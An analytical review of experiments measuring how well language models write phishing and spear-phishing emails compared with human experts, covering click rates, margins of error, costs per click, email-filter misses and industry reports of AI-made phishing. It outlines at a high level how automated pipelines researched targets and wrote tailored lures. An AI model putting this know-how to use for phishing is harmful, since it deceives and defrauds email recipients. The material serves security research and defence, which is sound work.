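For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people at and around a university and randomly divided them into four groups. All the emails used the same lure, a Starbucks gift. The control group received an existing phishing email, and the second group received one written by GPT-4. The third received an email that the researchers had designed using the V-Triad, and the fourth received a GPT-4 email that they had revised using the same method. The V-Triad is a set of rules for making phishing credible and relevant,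 published by Arun Vishwanath, a member of the team.

In February 2026, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published a second experiment in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. It used models from 2024, so it predates Hoxhunt's AI win of March 2025. It had 101 participants, again in four random groups. An AI agent searched the web for information about each person, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on the results. In one group, the researchers could correct the AI's research or text before sending the email.

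| Email | 2023 study | Later study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generic phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The 2023 rates are ranges because some participants may not have read their email. The lower figure counts everyone, while the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up survey. By the lower figures, the experts beat GPT-4 by 39 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24, so their lead isn't explained by chance differences between the groups that received each email. But the expert email had a logo and named the students' university. GPT-4's email didn't name the university, which a small change to the prompt would have fixed.

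The combined email, which had both features, drew clicks from 43% of all recipients, compared with 69% for the expert email. Excluding inactive people raised the rates to 81% and 79%, because it removed nearly half of the combined group but only about an eighth of the expert group. Neither method is ideal, since the first counts people who never saw the email and the second excludes only people who didn't click.

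In the later study, the percentages correspond to 13 clicks from 24 people for the experts, 14 from 26 for the AI, and 14 from 25 for the AI with human help. The margin of error around the difference between the experts and the unaided AI is about 28 percentage points, so either could be far ahead despite the tied result. Reliably detecting a true difference of 10 points would take more than 500 people per group.

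The experts, who were members of the research team, wrote one email about a cross-disciplinary research project and sent it to every participant in their group, whereas the AI tailored each email to its recipient. The experts' single, well-chosen email did as well as the tailored ones. Heiding and colleagues expect such an email to do worse with a more varied audience, which is likely, because all the participants had ties to a university.

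A mistake in 11 of the experts' 24 emails may have helped them: the link covered the whole end of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). That difference could be chance, but it's another reason not to treat the two 54% figures as a precise match.

In this study, AI-written emails and emails written by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click. The rate was 12% in the control group, which received a spam email that the researchers had taken from their own inboxes and toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. People sometimes misquote the 12% as the rate for human writers. The difference of 42 points, plus or minus about 23, is the advantage of a carefully aimed email over ordinary spam, and it is well established even in this small study.

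The two experiments show the same trend as Hoxhunt's results, with the same weakness. The AI's click rate rose between the studies, while the experts' rate fell by at least 15 points. But the experts had changed their lure, and the AI had gained web research and a much longer prompt, so the AI's higher rate can't be credited to better models alone.

The researchers also graded the AI's writing and would have changed nothing in 71% of its emails from 2024, compared with 25% in 2023. However, they were grading their own system, and the 2023 percentages would fit a sample of only four emails.

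These click rates are all far above Hoxhunt's 2% to 4%. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, and those in 2023 expected a gift card for taking part, which made a gift card an unusually good lure. The team also resent the 2023 email to anyone who hadn't clicked. The rates are useful for comparing groups within each study, but they don't predict how often employees would click at work.

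### Separating the writer from the research

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the writer alone. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three prompts and sent 9,129 university employees the resulting emails, which appeared to come from inside the university. GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 12.2% of recipients and the professional's from 10.9%, a gap just short of statistical significance. Nearly all of the gap came from one pair of emails about glasses for a solar eclipse, where the click rates were 10.3% for GPT-4's version and 6.7% for the professional's. The choice of lure mattered much more than the writer, with about 21% of recipients clicking on a request from a supervisor and under 5% on a job offer, whoever had written it. The professional was not an expert phisher, and the researchers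 had edited the human emails to match GPT-4's in features such as urgency and personalisation, which may have removed some of the writer's own ideas.

None of those emails involved research on individual recipients. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested emails based on such research on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their system started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address, took the first five results, and used language models to summarise their information about the person, choose a suitable sender and write the email. Most of the emails were about academic matters, such as conferences and collaborations.

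For comparison, a senior researcher wrote tailored emails to 100 randomly chosen employees. The researcher had the same information and list of senders, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Other employees received one of two generic emails: a human-written password warning based on a template from the university's earlier training, or an invitation to a staff survey written by GPT-4o.

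| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tailored by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

The paper's 10.0% rate for the AI's tailored emails is a share of emails sent. The other rates are shares of emails delivered, and on that basis the AI's rate is 10.4%.

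The human lead in tailored emails is 14 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5, so it is unlikely to be chance. But it comes from one writer competing against an AI that was weak for its time. The team ran small open models on its own hardware to keep employees' data private and to imitate an attacker who avoids online services. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. Nothing in the experiment supports Czybik and colleagues' description of the human result as an upper bound for more advanced models, since a stronger model could well beat one person who has seven minutes per email.

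### How much tailoring adds

Summaries of the German study put the benefit of tailoring at 2.4 times, 2.74 times or almost threefold because they compare different groups. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, a Berlin institute involved in the research, has "three times" in its headline and 2.4 times in its text. The lower figure fits the click rates for the AI's tailored emails (10.0%) and the human's generic email (4.1%). The 2.74 figure compares all the tailored emails, including the human's, with all the generic ones (10.8% to 3.9%), so it is too high as a measure of what AI achieved. In the conference abstract, Czybik and colleagues write that AI spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate. The AI's 10.0% is 2.6 times the rate for all generic emails and 2.7 times the rate for the AI's generic email.

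One problem with all these ratios is that the groups contained different kinds of people. About half of the employees had no public information linked to their address, so they could receive only generic emails, and they made up 85% of the people who received them. They clicked on those emails less often (3.6%) than colleagues with public information did (5.9%).

Fortunately, the researchers had also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information. Comparing only people of this kind gives a fairer estimate:

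| Writer | Generic email | Tailored emails | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 4.9% | 24.2% | 4.9 times |
| AI | 6.8% | 10.4% | 1.5 times |

Compared with the two generic emails combined, the AI's tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, which is 1.8 times as high. The margin of error on this 4.5-point gain is about 2.2 points, so the tailoring did increase clicks, but by less than the summaries suggest.

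This is close to a test that IBM could have run in 2023, in which both sides write emails with and without research. The human and the AI did about equally well without research. Research helped both, but the human did much better than the AI when they had the same facts about each person. The estimates are rough because the generic groups produced only 14 and 18 clicks, and the generic emails had different lures.

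More information didn't make the AI's emails more effective. About 12% of people with short or medium-length profiles clicked on a tailored email, but only 6.3% of those with the longest profiles did. The people with the longest profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did, at 5.5%, which suggests that they weren't simply more careful and that tailoring by AI added almost nothing for them. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models lost specific details when they had more text to summarise, although the measured differences in the emails were small. Another possibility is that well-known academics receive so many invitations to conferences and collaborations that one more doesn't interest them.

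Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, also found that details about the target can help or hurt a phishing email. They asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written using four levels of information about each worker, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each level, the odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28%. Details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious. The participants knew the phishing was simulated, so their answers don't show what they would do in a busy inbox, but the results help explain why a longer profile is not always an advantage.

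### The price of a tailored email

AI's advantage in cost is much clearer than its advantage in persuasion. Czybik and colleagues spent about $20 on web searches and estimated $100 for computing to prepare 4,010 tailored emails, which comes to 3 cents per email and about 30 cents per click. The human writer spent 29 minutes per click and would have needed about 160 hours to get the 330 clicks the AI got. A criminal who wants many victims would therefore choose the AI despite its lower click rate.

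Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email for stronger models. Doing the same work by hand for four people took them an average of 34 minutes per person, far less than the 16 hours that IBM's team usually spends on an email. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes. The emails checked by humans got no more clicks than those the AI produced alone, although the groups were too small to rule out a benefit.

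Heiding and colleagues estimate that an attacker would first need 260 hours of work, or $16,120, to build the system, and then between 2,832 and 45,860 targets to recover that cost. The range is wide because nobody has good data on how many clicks earn a criminal money, so the researchers borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. Their estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable also relies on these rates, and it leaves out the work an attacker must do after the click.

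Email filters may not offer much protection. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's filter to let their emails through during the experiment, but when they tested the filter on 3,949 emails, it flagged only one. Heiding and colleagues had no such arrangement with the email providers, and filters blocked some of the generic spam in early tests but none of the AI's emails.

### AI in the phishing that employees report

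By 2024, criminals could have produced tailored phishing for a few cents per email. The available evidence suggests most were using AI for something simpler. Baker and Cartier describe samples of real phishing emails that Hoxhunt's users reported. The share with signs of AI was 4% in November 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026.

Hoxhunt's analysts looked for these signs in the emails and linked web pages. Some were visible, such as polished grammar, emojis next to the main instruction, and boxes with rounded corners. Others were hidden in the code, where language models tend to leave tidy labels for each section.

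These signs suggest AI use, but human designers also use rounded corners and label their code. Hoxhunt's method would miss AI phishing that has none of them, such as a plain email with AI text pasted in, or an attack where the criminal used AI only to research the target or write software. It also doesn't cover phone calls or fake video. An email enters the sample only if it gets past the filter and an employee reports it, so the most convincing ones are probably underrepresented.

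The jump from 4% to 56% in one month is hard to interpret. Hoxhunt doesn't give the sample sizes, and it notes that November's was smaller than the others. Thousands of criminals are unlikely to have changed their methods in the same few weeks. A few large holiday campaigns, or one popular AI-made template that many criminals reused, could have caused the jump and would also explain the drop in January. Still, January's 40% is ten times the November share, and Hoxhunt had found shares similar to November's in earlier months.

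Most of these emails were polished versions of familiar mass phishing. The most common lures were fake offers, such as free phones and airline rewards, followed by messages claiming to come from banks and other financial companies. Baker and Cartier state that the campaigns were not spear phishing aimed at individuals. Automatic personalisation was fairly common but crude. Templates had placeholders for details such as the victim's company, and when the software failed to fill them, recipients saw the placeholder's name instead. Hoxhunt saw no decline in these errors during 2025.

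Some criminals did research their targets. In one type of recruitment scam, they used social media profiles to find marketing staff and sent them personalised messages about jobs at companies such as Google and Coca-Cola. Hoxhunt doesn't say whether AI did the research or the writing.

Hoxhunt has a commercial interest, so figures from other sources would be valuable. The university that Bethany and colleagues studied recorded 1,947 phishing incidents in 2022 and 2,245 in 2023, an increase of 15%. The researchers suggest that language models may have caused the increase, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. Francia and colleagues conclude that industry reports can't reliably show whether phishing is becoming more targeted, because they count different things, such as complaints to the FBI or confirmed breaches.
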